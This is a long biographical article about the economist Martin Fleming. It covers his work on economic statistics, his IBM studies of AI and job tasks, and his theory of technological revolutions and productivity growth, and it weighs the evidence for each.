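# Martin Fleming: from IBM chief economist to research on AI and work at MIT FutureTech

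## Education and early posts, 1974 to 2010

Martin Fleming is an American business economist who works on productivity and on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in mathematics and economics, began his career in a modelling group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and worked for a publisher and a consulting firm before joining IBM in 1999. IBM made him its chief economist and chief analytics officer in 2010. He now studies the cost to companies of automating work with AI and how quickly they are likely to do it.

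*Martin Fleming*, a biography on the site of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes him as a research scientist at FutureTech, a project in MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and a fellow of The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation. An earlier MIT FutureTech page of the same name, online in September 2024, listed him as an affiliate researcher at MIT.

A business economist forecasts the economy for a company and advises it on decisions. The questions are usually narrower than whether the economy will grow. A maker of machine tools, for example, needs to know before it sets its budget whether its customers will invest next year, in which countries and at what exchange rate. No single company can survey a whole economy, so business economists depend heavily on official statistics. Fleming spent much of his early career trying to get them improved.

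Fleming's work also uses the terms "productivity" and "task". The simplest measure of productivity is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 50 hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. If it buys a second oven and bakes 1,200 loaves in the same 50 hours, labour productivity rises by a fifth. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, rises by less because the bakery is using more equipment. A task is one part of the work in an occupation. A baker's tasks include checking ingredients and scheduling the ovens. The distinction between tasks and occupations matters for automation because a machine can do one task in a job while a person does the rest.

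### Mathematics, economics and system dynamics

Fleming earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics in 1974 from what is now the University of Massachusetts Lowell. He then studied economics at Tufts University, where he received a master's degree in 1976 and a doctorate in 1980. His first professional post was as a research assistant in the System Dynamics Group at MIT's Sloan School of Management.

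System dynamics is a way of simulating organisations and economies that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT from the late 1950s. The modeller divides the world into stocks, such as inventory, machinery or debt, and the flows that fill and drain them. In each small step of time the computer applies the same rule:

stock now = stock before + (inflow − outflow) × length of the step

The interesting behaviour comes from feedback and delay. When a warehouse is emptying, its manager orders more goods, but they take weeks to arrive. Stock keeps falling in the meantime, so the manager orders again. The group had a classroom exercise on this, the production distribution game, in which players run the successive stages of a supply chain. By responding sensibly to what each of them can see, the players turn a single small rise in customer demand into swings in orders that grow at each stage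 back towards the factory.

In the late 1970s the group was trying to do the same for the entire American economy. Its memos from 1978 to 1980, listed by the System Dynamics Society, repeatedly deal with the "National Model", a simulation with sectors for households, consumer goods, capital goods and labour. Several concern subjects Fleming later took up. In 1979 Forrester wrote on how long-term economic change affects productivity, and Alan Graham and Peter Senge wrote on a "long-wave" hypothesis of innovation. In 1980 Graham drew lessons from the 1920s for the computer industry.

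The long wave, or Kondratiev cycle, is a supposed rise and fall in economic growth that takes around half a century. *An Integrated Theory of the Economic Long Wave*, a paper from the same group, presents the National Model as a source of theory about it and describes several mechanisms that amplify one another. In one such mechanism in the group's research, makers of capital goods need capital goods themselves in order to expand, so a rise in demand for machinery makes the machinery industry order more machinery. Capacity overshoots, orders collapse, and the economy spends years wearing out the excess. Economists have never agreed that such waves exist. Reliable data cover only a few of them, so what looks like a cycle may be a handful of unrelated slumps.

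Fleming started out in a group where people took long waves seriously, and his 2022 book also divides economic history into long technological eras. The evidence that this research influenced the book is weak, because MIT IDE gives no dates for his time in the group and names no project that he worked on.

Fleming's published research differed from Forrester's in its treatment of numerical data. In a 1979 paper to the American Statistical Association on sources of information for modelling a national economy, Forrester argued that model builders relied too heavily on numerical series and should make more use of what managers know about how they make decisions. In his papers of the 1990s, Fleming treated numerical series as indispensable and examined how flawed they were.

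### The trouble with the national accounts

In 1986 Fleming joined Cahners, a trade magazine publisher that later became part of Reed Elsevier, the Anglo-Dutch information company. He became vice president for strategy in 1991. A trade publisher sells advertising to the industries it covers, and its income rises and falls with theirs, so its economists need figures for particular industries as well as for the whole economy.

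The quality of American economic statistics was then in open dispute. The National Association for Business Economics (NABE), the professional body for Fleming's field, set up a Statistics Committee in 1985 to press for a better national system. The following year, in a study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Courtenay Slater, a former chief economist at the Commerce Department under President Carter, blamed the Reagan administration's budget cuts and outdated practices for statistics that misrepresented the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economic Statistics Give Distorted Picture, Congressional Study Says*. Senator Paul Sarbanes, who released the study, said business leaders and policymakers were "operating in the dark".

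Fleming, who chaired NABE's Statistics Committee, was among those who took this complaint to Washington. On 1 March 1991 he testified before the Joint Economic Committee at a hearing on "Improving federal statistics". The government had by then accepted that there was a problem. In 1990 and 1991 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, announced recommendations for improving the figures. Four years later the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, was still reporting on what agencies had done about them, in *Economic Statistics* (1995).

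Fleming made his technical case in the papers he wrote with John Jordan and Kathleen Lang, two economists at Boston College. The first was a working paper, *Measurement Error in U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (Jordan, Lang and Fleming, 1993). A 1994 paper catalogued under Fleming's name was on "methodological misdirection" in the same accounts. Fleming, Jordan and Lang (1996) then published a journal article, *The impact of measurement error in the US national income and product accounts*, on how much errors in the accounts worsen forecasts of national output.

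The national income and product accounts are the government's books for the whole economy, and gross national product (GNP) was their headline total until late 1991. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles them, publishes an early figure from partial data and revises it as fuller surveys and tax records come in. A forecaster can therefore miss for two different reasons, and the article set out to separate them. In its simplest form the separation looks like this, where F is the forecast of growth, P the first published figure and R the revised one:

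R − F = (P − F) + (R − P)

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.0 per cent, the Bureau first reports 2.3 per cent, and it later revises that to 3.2 per cent. The forecast ends up 1.2 points too low, but it missed the Bureau's first report by only 0.3 points. The other 0.9 points come from the Bureau's revision.

Fleming and colleagues took forecasts for 1986 to 1991 from a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research ran with the American Statistical Association, and divided the errors into prediction error and measurement error. Measurement error accounted for more than two-thirds of the total at every horizon they examined, including one quarter ahead. They identified outdated methods of estimating two large parts of GNP, consumer spending and state and local government spending, as likely causes.

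If that is right, a company that wants better forecasts gains little by hiring a more skilled forecaster, and the government would do more good by paying for better surveys. The result calls for some caution, because the six years contain only 24 quarters and one recession. Surveys of this kind also produce a consensus forecast, in which individual mistakes partly cancel. That shrinks prediction error and makes the share due to measurement look larger than it would for an economist working alone. Forecasters also have an interest in finding that the data were to blame, particularly one who had chaired a committee that campaigned for better data.

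However, bad data distort the figures a forecaster starts from as well as those used to judge the forecast. Someone forecasting in January 1990 started from figures for late 1989 that the Bureau had yet to revise. The simple formula above counts any resulting error as the forecaster's, so in this respect it understates the harm from poor measurement.

Labour productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked, so if the accounts understate output growth by half a percentage point, they understate productivity growth by the same amount. Productivity in a rich country often grows by only one or two per cent a year, so an error of that size can make a respectable year look poor. Anyone using the statistics to judge whether a new technology has made an economy more productive therefore first needs to know whether they would capture the gain.

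Fleming has continued to work on economic statistics. He served on the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, which advises the main statistical agencies, and he takes part in a Brookings Institution project on measuring productivity that Janet Yellen chairs. MIT IDE also lists him as a researcher at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose figures he criticised in the 1990s. He also contributed to an American Chemical Society report on the treatment of intellectual property in the national accounts. This treatment affects productivity figures because counting research and software as investment raises both measured output and the measured stock of capital.

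The profession's worry has not gone away. In testimony to Congress some years after the 1991 hearing, NABE reported that 70 per cent of the members who answered a survey wanted more spending on economic statistics, which they ranked above education and infrastructure. More recently the threat has been political. The *Statement from the National Association for Business Economics* (2025) condemned the removal of Erika McEntarfer as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) found members optimistic about AI's effect on productivity and very concerned about the quality of the statistics.

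Fleming sat on the board of the National Association for Business Economics and led its Boston chapter. He is also a fellow of the association, an honour for achievement in business economics and service to the association. He formerly chaired the Conference of Business Economists and belongs to a roundtable of economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

### Consulting and the first decade at IBM

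By 1996 Fleming had left publishing for Abt Associates, a research and consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he was a principal consultant. The 1993 working paper lists his employer as Cahners, and the 1996 journal article gives Abt's address.

IBM hired him in 1999, and for most of the next eleven years he worked mainly on strategy rather than economic forecasting. He started in the Emerging Business Opportunity programme, through which IBM tried to build new lines of business. Early ones included Linux and computing for the life sciences. Large companies find this hard because new ventures lose money for years, and managers who answer for quarterly results tend to cut them first. IBM therefore gave its ventures their own leaders and protected budgets, and judged them by their progress towards a market before judging them by profit. Fleming also managed planning and strategy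 for IBM's global sales and distribution.

In 2006 Fleming moved to IBM's Corporate Strategy team, where he led the strategy for Smarter Planet, a campaign to sell sensors, software and data analysis to the people who run power grids, transport networks, water systems and cities. IBM made the campaign public in 2008. Fleming's work covered energy, climate change, transport, water and what IBM called Smarter Cities. IBM pitched the technology to city governments on economic grounds. For example, a water utility that can locate leaks from sensor readings may be able to put off building a new reservoir. Whether this saves money depends on the price of the sensors and software, how much water the leaks waste, and whether the utility changes how it sends out repair crews. Fleming was still in Corporate Strategy in 2010, when IBM appointed him chief economist and also put him in charge of its own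 analytics.

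## IBM's chief economist and the turn to AI, 2010 to 2020

Fleming probably became IBM's chief economist in the last months of 2010. His predecessor, Philip Swan, still held the job that August, when Mathis (2010) interviewed him for *IBM chief economist*. Fleming was most likely chief analytics officer until 2019 and chief economist until some point in 2020, though some biographies end both posts in 2019. MIT IDE dates the analytics job from 2010 to 2019, and a research paper of October 2019 lists him only as vice president and chief economist. He still had that title in a July 2020 interview, Policy Punchline's *IBM Chief Economist Martin Fleming*. He had left by 17 November, when Varicent (2020), a Canadian software company, announced that it had hired him. VentureOutsource's *Economics of Global Technology & Enabling Innovation* (2016), the listing for an online talk, adds "VP Performance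 Services", probably the management title that went with the analytics work.

As chief economist, he forecast the world economy for people who set budgets. He wrote a weekly report for the chief executive, first Samuel Palmisano and then Ginni Rometty, and sent what VentureOutsource calls "economic flash reports" to managers across the company. He also briefed some of IBM's clients. He took up longer-term questions too, such as digital currencies, which he said in the 2020 interview could threaten financial institutions that earn their income from controlling payments.

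### Machine learning inside IBM

The other job was to improve IBM's own business with machine learning, software that uses patterns in past examples to make predictions about new ones. In October 2017 Fleming told the Cambridge Service Alliance (2017), a university research group that works with companies, that IBM was redesigning processes in 19 areas. His examples came from sales and marketing, where IBM's systems took in about 30,000 news items a day. The software had to identify which company each item concerned, and then whether it pointed to a possible sale, a customer's unmet need or a reason to change a price.

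Fleming's 2017 IBM slides, *The Cognitive Journey*, begin with an ice cream shop that wants to predict its daily sales. Forecasts from past sales, the calendar and current promotions may explain as little as 30 per cent of the variation. Fleming added the weather forecast, local events, online reviews and competitors' advertisements, and gave the resulting "predictive ability" as above 0.95. Such a score means much more when it is measured on days that were not used to build the model, because a model with many inputs can fit past sales partly by chance.

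One of the internal projects was a pricing adviser for IBM's sales staff. A seller who asks for more earns more if the customer accepts, but is less likely to win the deal. In its simplest form the problem is to find the price that gives the highest value of:

expected profit = probability of winning × (price − cost)

Suppose a project costs IBM $80,000 to deliver. At $100,000 the seller has a 60 per cent chance of winning, for an expected profit of $12,000. At $110,000 the chance drops to 45 per cent, but the expected profit rises to $13,500. At $120,000 the chance is 25 per cent and the expected profit is $10,000, so the best of the three prices is $110,000. The probabilities are hard to estimate. IBM's tool used records of deals the company had won and lost, but such records can mislead. Sellers tend to offer their biggest discounts when they expect to lose, so low prices may be associated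 with lost deals even though each discount raised the chance of winning.

Another project automated the handover of eligible sales leads. Previously, an employee who spotted an opportunity had to pass it manually to the colleague who would pursue it. The new system removed that small task, and both people kept their jobs.

By the middle of 2017 Fleming's office had 144 such projects, but only 41 were in use. Of the rest, 25 were in trials, 29 were in design and 49 were waiting to start. He told the Cambridge interviewer that most organisations find their data disorganised and that there is always some resistance to new tools. IBM sold AI and had a senior executive in charge of adopting it, so it is reasonable to expect slower progress elsewhere.

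The analytics work led to research on AI and employment. To automate part of a business process, Fleming's staff had to break it into steps and decide which ones a machine could do. His next study applied the same approach to every occupation in the United States.

### Turning job adverts into tasks

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which the university and the company run together, published *The Future of Work* on 31 October 2019. In it, Fleming, Clarke and colleagues (2019) examined 170 million American job postings from 2010 to 2017 to find out whether employers had stopped asking people to do tasks that machine learning could do.

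Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company, supplied the postings. Its software recorded each posting's date and occupation, and any of some 17,000 skill terms it contained. The software searched for keywords and used rules to settle ambiguous cases, such as whether "orange" meant the fruit or the telecommunications company. Burning Glass then grouped related terms, so that the programming language Python belongs to "scripting languages", which belongs to "information technology".

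Fleming and his co-authors called these terms tasks, arguing that an employer writing an advert knows what the work is but does not yet know the applicant's skills. The label fits some terms badly. In a later paper from the same project, the most widespread "tasks" were communication skills, which appeared in 460 occupations, and computer literacy. "Detail-oriented" and "English" were also near the top. These are qualities of a worker, and machines do not take them over as they do scheduling.

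The next step was to turn counts of words into estimates of what workers do. For each task, occupation and year, the researchers calculated:

share of all workers = (adverts for the occupation that name the task ÷ all adverts for the occupation) × the occupation's share of employment

Suppose 600 of every 1,000 adverts for medical secretaries mention scheduling, and medical secretaries make up 0.4 per cent of the workforce. The formula then counts 0.24 per cent of all workers as medical secretaries who do scheduling. It uses employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics because employers advertise office jobs online more often than manual ones, so a simple count of adverts would overstate the amount of office work. This corrects for differences between occupations but not within them. If large hospitals advertise online and small clinics do not, the figures for medical secretaries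 still describe large hospitals.

To judge which tasks suited machine learning, the researchers used O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. It divides the country's work into 964 occupations and lists the tasks in each, about 18,000 in total. In 2018 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had scored how suitable these tasks were for machine learning. To use these scores, Fleming's team matched the O*NET tasks to the Burning Glass terms. They acknowledged that the two lists do not match neatly. Adverts leave out duties that everyone takes for granted, and the Labor Department does not often update O*NET's technology tasks.

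### Fewer tasks and a squeezed middle

Fleming and colleagues found that employers asked the average worker in an occupation to do 3.7 fewer tasks in 2017 than in 2010. The number fell by 4.3 for tasks better suited to machine learning, such as scheduling and checking credentials, and by 2.9 for other tasks, such as design. They described the change as small and thought it left workers time to adapt.

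The figure of 3.7 is less reliable than it looks. The number of tasks named in the average advert rose over the period. The researchers derived the decline from changes in task shares, converting an average fall of 6.66 per 10,000 into 3.7 tasks per worker. In their footnote on the conversion, they start from 6.66 per 100,000, which is ten times smaller, and divide it by 1.8 per 100,000 without explaining the choice of 1.8.

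Comparing the two groups is safer because any error in the conversion cancels out. Shares fell by 7.9 per 10,000 for tasks better suited to machine learning and by 5.4 for the others, a difference of 46 per cent. Demand for the tasks better suited to machine learning had barely changed, but the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger reported the difference between the groups as "a close to 50% decline" in that demand.

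It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The researchers suggested that early adoption of AI and employers wanting workers to concentrate on fewer things were likely causes, but they tested neither. Much of the work that suits machine learning is routine office work, which ordinary software had been taking over for decades. Unemployment was also high in 2010 and low by 2017, and the study cites other economists' finding that employers demand more education and experience when applicants are plentiful. If employers treat tasks the same way, they would have listed fewer as applicants became scarce, with or without AI.

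For wages, the researchers compared the pay in adverts that named a kind of task with the pay in adverts that did not. With one kind of task, design, the equation is:

posted wage = a + b × (2017) + β × (design) + γ × (design in 2017)

The terms in brackets equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. Here β is the extra pay that went with design in 2010, and γ is how much it had grown by 2017. The value of γ was $8,522 in middle-wage sales occupations, $6,011 in computing and mathematical occupations, and about $12,000 in low-wage personal services, which include hairdressing and fitness training. The researchers named four kinds of task that had gained value consistently across low-, middle- and high-wage occupations: administration, design, industry knowledge, and personal care and services.

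An advert for a personal-services worker who can design probably describes a different job, perhaps one with marketing duties or a richer employer, so a hairdresser who learned to design presentations could not count on earning $12,000 more. The study quotes a similar warning from the MIT economist David Autor, who points out that the tasks people do affect their wages, but wages also affect which tasks they do.

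The researchers also divided occupations by their 2010 wages into three groups, each with a third of the workforce. Between 2010 and 2017 the middle group's share of all tasks fell by 2.2 percentage points. About four-fifths of that went to low-wage occupations and the rest to high-wage ones. Pay rose by $600 more for low-wage workers, and $1,200 more for high-wage workers, than for middle-wage workers. AIwire's *MIT & IBM on Future of Work* (2019) called this a "middle class squeeze".

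Economists had documented a decline in middle-wage work, and the new data were consistent with that finding. But the researchers compared shares in two years and did not observe any particular task moving from one worker to another. They attributed the difference in pay to the shift in tasks, although falling unemployment and higher state minimum wages may also have raised pay for the lowest-paid workers.

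Tasks suited to machine learning were spread almost evenly across the three wage groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. Fleming and his co-authors contrasted this with industrial robots, which had mainly replaced routine work in middle-wage jobs. They correctly expected AI to reach professionals as well as clerks and factory workers.

### The follow-up with Erik Brynjolfsson

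Five IBM employees wrote the 2019 study. Most of them wrote a second paper with Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and his MIT colleague Sebastian Steffen. *Learning Occupational Task-Shares Dynamics for the Future of Work* (Das, Steffen and colleagues, 2020) used the same adverts but calculated the task shares for each month from January 2010 to December 2017.

In the monthly figures, demand for "big data" skills took off in high-wage occupations from 2012 and demand for skills in building AI from 2016, with none in middle- or low-wage occupations. This weakens the idea that AI caused the decline in tasks that the first study found, because the decline started in 2010 and employers seem to have begun hiring for AI in earnest only in 2016.

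The researchers also forecast task shares with an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that predicts the next value in a series from recent values and recent forecast errors. Its forecasts one month ahead were usually within 5 per cent of the true figure. The average error was 0.44 per cent for information technology tasks in high-wage jobs, but 16 per cent for economics and policy tasks in low-wage jobs, where there were few adverts to learn from. Most of these shares move so slowly that repeating last month's figure would also give a small error. A worker deciding whether to retrain needs a forecast for several years ahead, which is much harder to make.

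In their conclusion, Das and colleagues suggested that workers might have "another decade or so" to adapt to AI, because electricity and computers had each taken more than twenty years to raise productivity growth.

### Jobs that change and jobs that disappear

Fleming had given the same reassurance in public before the study appeared. At George Washington University in April 2018, he said that predictive typing on phones had made everyone faster and "didn't cost anybody any jobs", according to The GW Hatchet's *IBM’s chief analytics officer talks future of artificial intelligence*. He also argued that cash machines had made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. That argument only works while customers want branches, and a bank has little reason to open more once customers can bank by phone.

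The following month he told an audience in Durham, North Carolina, that the only job that had really disappeared was elevator operator, and that Congress still employed some, WRAL TechWire reported. He also argued that a country with an ageing population and fewer births needs AI, because growth has to come from productivity if its workforce shrinks.

In the same speech Fleming pointed out that agriculture had employed 40 per cent of American workers in the early 1900s and now employed 2 or 3 per cent, and added, "But we still have farmers." When he predicted that few jobs would disappear, he was counting occupations. An occupation can survive while losing most of its positions, so his prediction does not tell people worried about being laid off how many positions will be left.

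IBM used a similar line to publicise the 2019 study. Its announcement, as printed by IT-Online, opened with the company's belief that "100% of jobs will eventually change" because of AI. IBM sold AI to employers, so it had an interest in making the technology sound important but not dangerous. This is a reason to check the work, although the researchers also published findings unlikely to help sales, including how little had changed so far.

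In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. Fleming and his colleagues reasonably read this as a theoretical upper limit and a ranking of occupations by their relative exposure, though newspapers often treated it as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would go. Frey and Osborne had not estimated how many jobs employers would actually automate, which depends on investment, regulation and public resistance as well as on the technology. IBM had the technology for all 144 projects on Fleming's 2017 list, for example, but was using it in 41.

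The 2019 study also contains evidence for a gloomier view. It cites estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how automation affected demand for labour. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks for people raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, before the latest AI arrived, the losses grew to 0.70 per cent a year and the gains shrank to 0.35 per cent, so new tasks offset only half of the losses.

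The data also end in 2017, before large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers considered design fairly safe because it requires creativity and judgement, and their definition included graphic design and presentations. AI systems now produce both from a short written request. The list of safe tasks has therefore proved less accurate than the general claim that most jobs would change.

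IBM soon became a test of the claim that few jobs would disappear. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced that the company would slow or suspend hiring for roles that AI might soon replace (Fortune, 2023). By August he said that 50 people in human resources could use AI to do work that had once taken 700 (Fortune, 2023). He said this had freed staff for work such as career guidance, and he expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. His account fits Fleming's prediction for existing staff, but a hiring freeze mainly affects people who have not yet been hired.

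Signs of the same pattern appear elsewhere. Fortune (2025) cited Harvard University research that found a sharp fall in junior employment at companies adopting AI. Some of that fall may reflect a weaker job market, because American job postings had been declining since March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

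## The Productivity Institute, Varicent and a book on growth, 2020 to 2024

After IBM, Fleming combined research with a job as Varicent's first chief revenue scientist. Varicent's software helps companies divide customers among their salespeople, set sales targets and calculate commissions. He rejoined several former IBM colleagues there, including Marc Altshuller, who founded Varicent in 2004, according to the company. IBM bought it in 2012 and made Altshuller a general manager, but by 2020 he was running Varicent as a separate company again. Fleming advised its managers and customers on the economy and wrote guides for sales leaders until 2024.

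He also became a fellow of The Productivity Institute, which studies how to measure and raise productivity in the United Kingdom. It is based at the University of Manchester's business school and gets its money from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of British social science. While a fellow, he researched software prices for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. His main project in these years was to explain why rich economies grow quickly for some decades and slowly for others.

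### Old buildings and new technology

Fleming (2021) used American figures to show that productivity growth had slowed, in *Productivity Growth and Capital Deepening in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Output per hour grew by 2.6 per cent a year in the decades after the Second World War, by 2.0 per cent between the mid-1970s and the 2008 financial crisis, and by 0.9 per cent in the 2010s. Output per hour doubles in 27 years at the first rate and in 77 at the last. Capital deepening, a rise in capital per worker, also slowed after the mid-1970s, from 2.0 per cent a year to 1.2, even though the cost of a computation had fallen about a millionfold in the 25 years to 1995.

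His explanation starts with how technology reaches workers. It is built into the machines, buildings and software that firms buy, and firms replace these slowly. Fleming borrowed a model of investment from Mark Lasky of the Congressional Budget Office, in which a new machine raises the output only of the people who use it. If a factory with 100 machines replaces five each year with models that produce 20 per cent more, its output rises by 1 per cent in the first year and takes 20 years to rise by the full 20 per cent.

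In 2019 the capital of American businesses was 16.3 years old on average, up from 13.8 in 1986. Structures averaged 23.3 years, equipment 7.0, and intellectual property, which includes software and research, 4.4. Fleming thought the buildings held everything else back, because a radically new way of working often needs a different physical space. In the standard example, many factory owners had arranged their machines around the drive shaft of a steam engine, so they gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt. Electric power took about 40 years to show its full economic value.

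The rise in average age since 1986 would have been larger if companies had not moved towards equipment and software, which wear out or go out of date sooner. With the mix of assets companies held in 1940, the 2019 average would have been 18.9 years, close to the 1940 figure of 19.5. Fleming took this as a sign of pressure for renewal. However, the average age of capital rises whenever investment slows, so an old capital stock may be only a symptom of weak growth.

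### Installation, crisis and deployment

Fleming divides each industrial revolution into two periods. In the installation period, inventors and young companies develop the new technology while most businesses keep using the previous era's equipment and methods. In the deployment period, the technology is cheap and versatile enough for the whole economy, and firms replace their old capital with it. A financial crisis separates the two periods. Investors see the early successes, pay too much for anything connected with them, and lose their money when prices collapse.

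The crash clears away bad debts and failed ventures, but it does not start the deployment period by itself. Managers have to reorganise their businesses, workers to learn different tasks, and governments to invest and change their rules. People who benefit from the existing arrangements resist these changes. In Fleming's account, growth speeds up only if something overcomes that resistance.

He wrote a shorter version with Bart van Ark, a Manchester economist, for the 2022 Global Innovation Index, an annual report by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Van Ark and Fleming (2022), in *Will the Fourth Industrial Revolution deliver as promised?*, gave these dates:

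| Revolution | Start | Financial crisis | End | Years from start to crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 1873 | 18 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1893 | 1920 | 18 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 1974 | 21 |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971 | 2008–09 | not yet known | 37 |

The two periods, the crisis between them and the dates come largely from the economist Carlota Perez, whose book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* appeared in 2002. Perez counted five revolutions, and Fleming leaves out the first, which began with mechanised cotton spinning in 1771. Each period in Perez's scheme lasts roughly 20 to 30 years, according to the summary in *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019).

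Fleming added an account of what happens to capital, knowledge and wages in each period. During installation, a few leading firms master the technology and pull ahead. They spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages than other firms, so labour's share of national income falls as they take over more of the market. During deployment, the technology gets easier to use, other firms catch up and the gains spread. Fleming described the difference using the economist Arnold Harberger's comparison of patchy growth to mushrooms, which pop up here and there, and broad growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise.

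He dated the waves of invention using an index that Bryan Kelly and three other economists had built from the text of American patents. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if it differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Breakthroughs surged in the middle and late 19th century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980. This is good evidence that important inventions cluster, but it fits the sequence of boom and crash less well, since the second surge continued for years after the crash of 1929.

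### Four revolutions as evidence

Fleming concedes that four revolutions "make for very few data points", and says he does not expect history to repeat itself. The evidence is even more limited for the part of the theory that is most his own, because his figures on the age of capital start in 1925 and cover only one complete deployment period, the one after the Second World War.

That period fits, since American business capital had reached an average age of 20.6 years by 1945 and a long investment boom followed. But the country also had years of postponed wartime spending to catch up on, and the federal government later put large sums into roads and research. Fleming points out that the average age was already 19.5 years in 1940, so wartime neglect explains little of the ageing. That doesn't settle how much of the boom was due to old machinery rather than other postwar developments.

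The 2010s are harder for Fleming to explain, because growth slowed further even though the crisis had come, the capital was old and computing was cheap. He answers that businesses, workers and governments had not changed enough. He may be right, but unless someone can measure in advance how much change is enough, his theory is equally consistent with a boom and a slump.

Comparing countries avoids some of this difficulty. Van Ark and Fleming describe how British industrialists in the late 19th century kept to the plant they already owned and the customers they already knew, which was rational because their costs were low. Firms in Germany, Switzerland and the United States invested in research and large modern enterprises, and overtook them. All these countries had access to the same technology, so the case supports Fleming's claim that the response matters, and does so more clearly than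 a comparison of 1847 with 2008 could. Van Ark and Fleming warn that comparing whole revolutions risks "comparing apples with oranges".

### *Breakthrough* and the Treaty of Detroit

In 2021 Fleming left it as an "open issue" whether the pandemic had been disruptive enough to force change. A year later he was more hopeful, arguing in The Productivity Institute's *Growth and fairness agenda key to driving productivity growth and long-term prosperity* that workers were now driving the change themselves by leaving their jobs for better pay, careers and hours, and that employers would have to respond. His book for general readers, *Breakthrough: A Growth Revolution*, came out in October 2022.

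The press release for the book, Varicent's *Breakthrough* (2022), went further, quoting him as saying that strong growth often follows pandemics. The book is more cautious. In the opening, which appears in O'Reilly's *Is a Growth Revolution Possible?*, Fleming writes that a breakthrough "is not guaranteed" and that American growth averaged only 1.3 per cent a year from 2007 to 2020. He also cites a study of 122 recessions in 23 countries, which found that lower output or slow growth followed a high proportion of them.

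The book proposes what Fleming calls a Growth and Fairness Agenda. It has four main parts:

- more investment in small and medium-sized companies
- AI and analytics tools that are easier to use
- government support for training, with tax rules that favour investment in both physical capital and intangibles such as software
- closer engagement between managers and their workers over new skills and ways of working

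The publisher's description of *Breakthrough* (Business Expert Press, 2022) adds a new social contract among workers, businesses and governments to the agenda. The agenda follows from the theory, because if deployment depends on ordinary firms catching up with the leaders, policy should help the firms and workers that are behind.

Fleming's model for the social contract is the Treaty of Detroit, the 1950 agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers. The union accepted management's right to set business strategy and workplace rules. In return, its members got pensions and better health benefits as a permanent part of their contracts. Fleming also credits President Truman with a role. Similar agreements spread to other industries, and productivity grew quickly in the following years.

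In the 2021 paper he called this only an apparent correlation, and many other things were helping American productivity in the 1950s. The bargain would also be harder to strike today, because manufacturing now provides less than a tenth of American payroll jobs. It provided nearly a third then, so a deal between one union and a few carmakers set a pattern for much of the economy.

Fleming told The Productivity Institute in 2022 that perhaps 10 per cent of American firms had adopted meaningful AI applications, and that full deployment would take 15 to 30 years, which means until some time between 2037 and 2052. By his dating, the fourth revolution would then have lasted 66 to 81 years, compared with 44 to 66 for the earlier three. He expected economic benefits well before full deployment.

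The forecast rested on how hard AI was to use at the time. Van Ark and Fleming put adoption at 6.6 per cent of American firms in 2017, and blamed shortages of data, computing power and skilled staff. For instance, the computing needed to forecast demand with a large AI model might have cost a company more than the better forecasts were worth. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and companies could soon rent a general-purpose model instead of building their own. That eased the technical problem but not the organisational one. "If we automate a broken system, you have an automated broken system," Fleming said. The forecast is hard to check because it set no share of firms or tasks that would count as full deployment. Fleming and colleagues have since measured adoption at large companies, though, in a 2026 paper listed by MIT IDE.

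Diane Swonk, chief economist of the accounting firm KPMG, and Stuart Mackintosh, who runs the Group of Thirty, a body of financiers and economists, endorsed the book. Their endorsements don't test its arguments. Earlier work by economists with no connection to the book is a better check, and it partly supports Fleming.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity (output relative to capital and labour) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. So the productivity gains from new technology can come very late. But nearly all of this surge falls between Fleming's second deployment period, which ends in 1920, and his third, which begins with the crash of 1929.

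In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) tested the comparison with computers more directly, using a mathematical model of how technologies spread. The model reproduced the slow spread of electricity and the delay before growth picked up. It also led them to doubt that electrification was a useful parallel for information technology.

The publisher no longer uses the pandemic to make the case for the book. Its description of Fleming's *Breakthrough, Second Edition*, due in January 2027, opens with the construction of data centres and workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI, but still includes the agenda and the social contract.

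### The price of software

If a deployment period did begin, economists would look for it in the productivity figures, which depend on how well statisticians measure software. Companies report their software spending in dollars, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis divides it by a price index to estimate real investment, or how much software they got for their money. If spending stays the same from one year to the next and prices fall by 2.0 per cent, real investment rises by about 2 per cent. If prices fall by 6.4 per cent, it rises by nearly 7 per cent.

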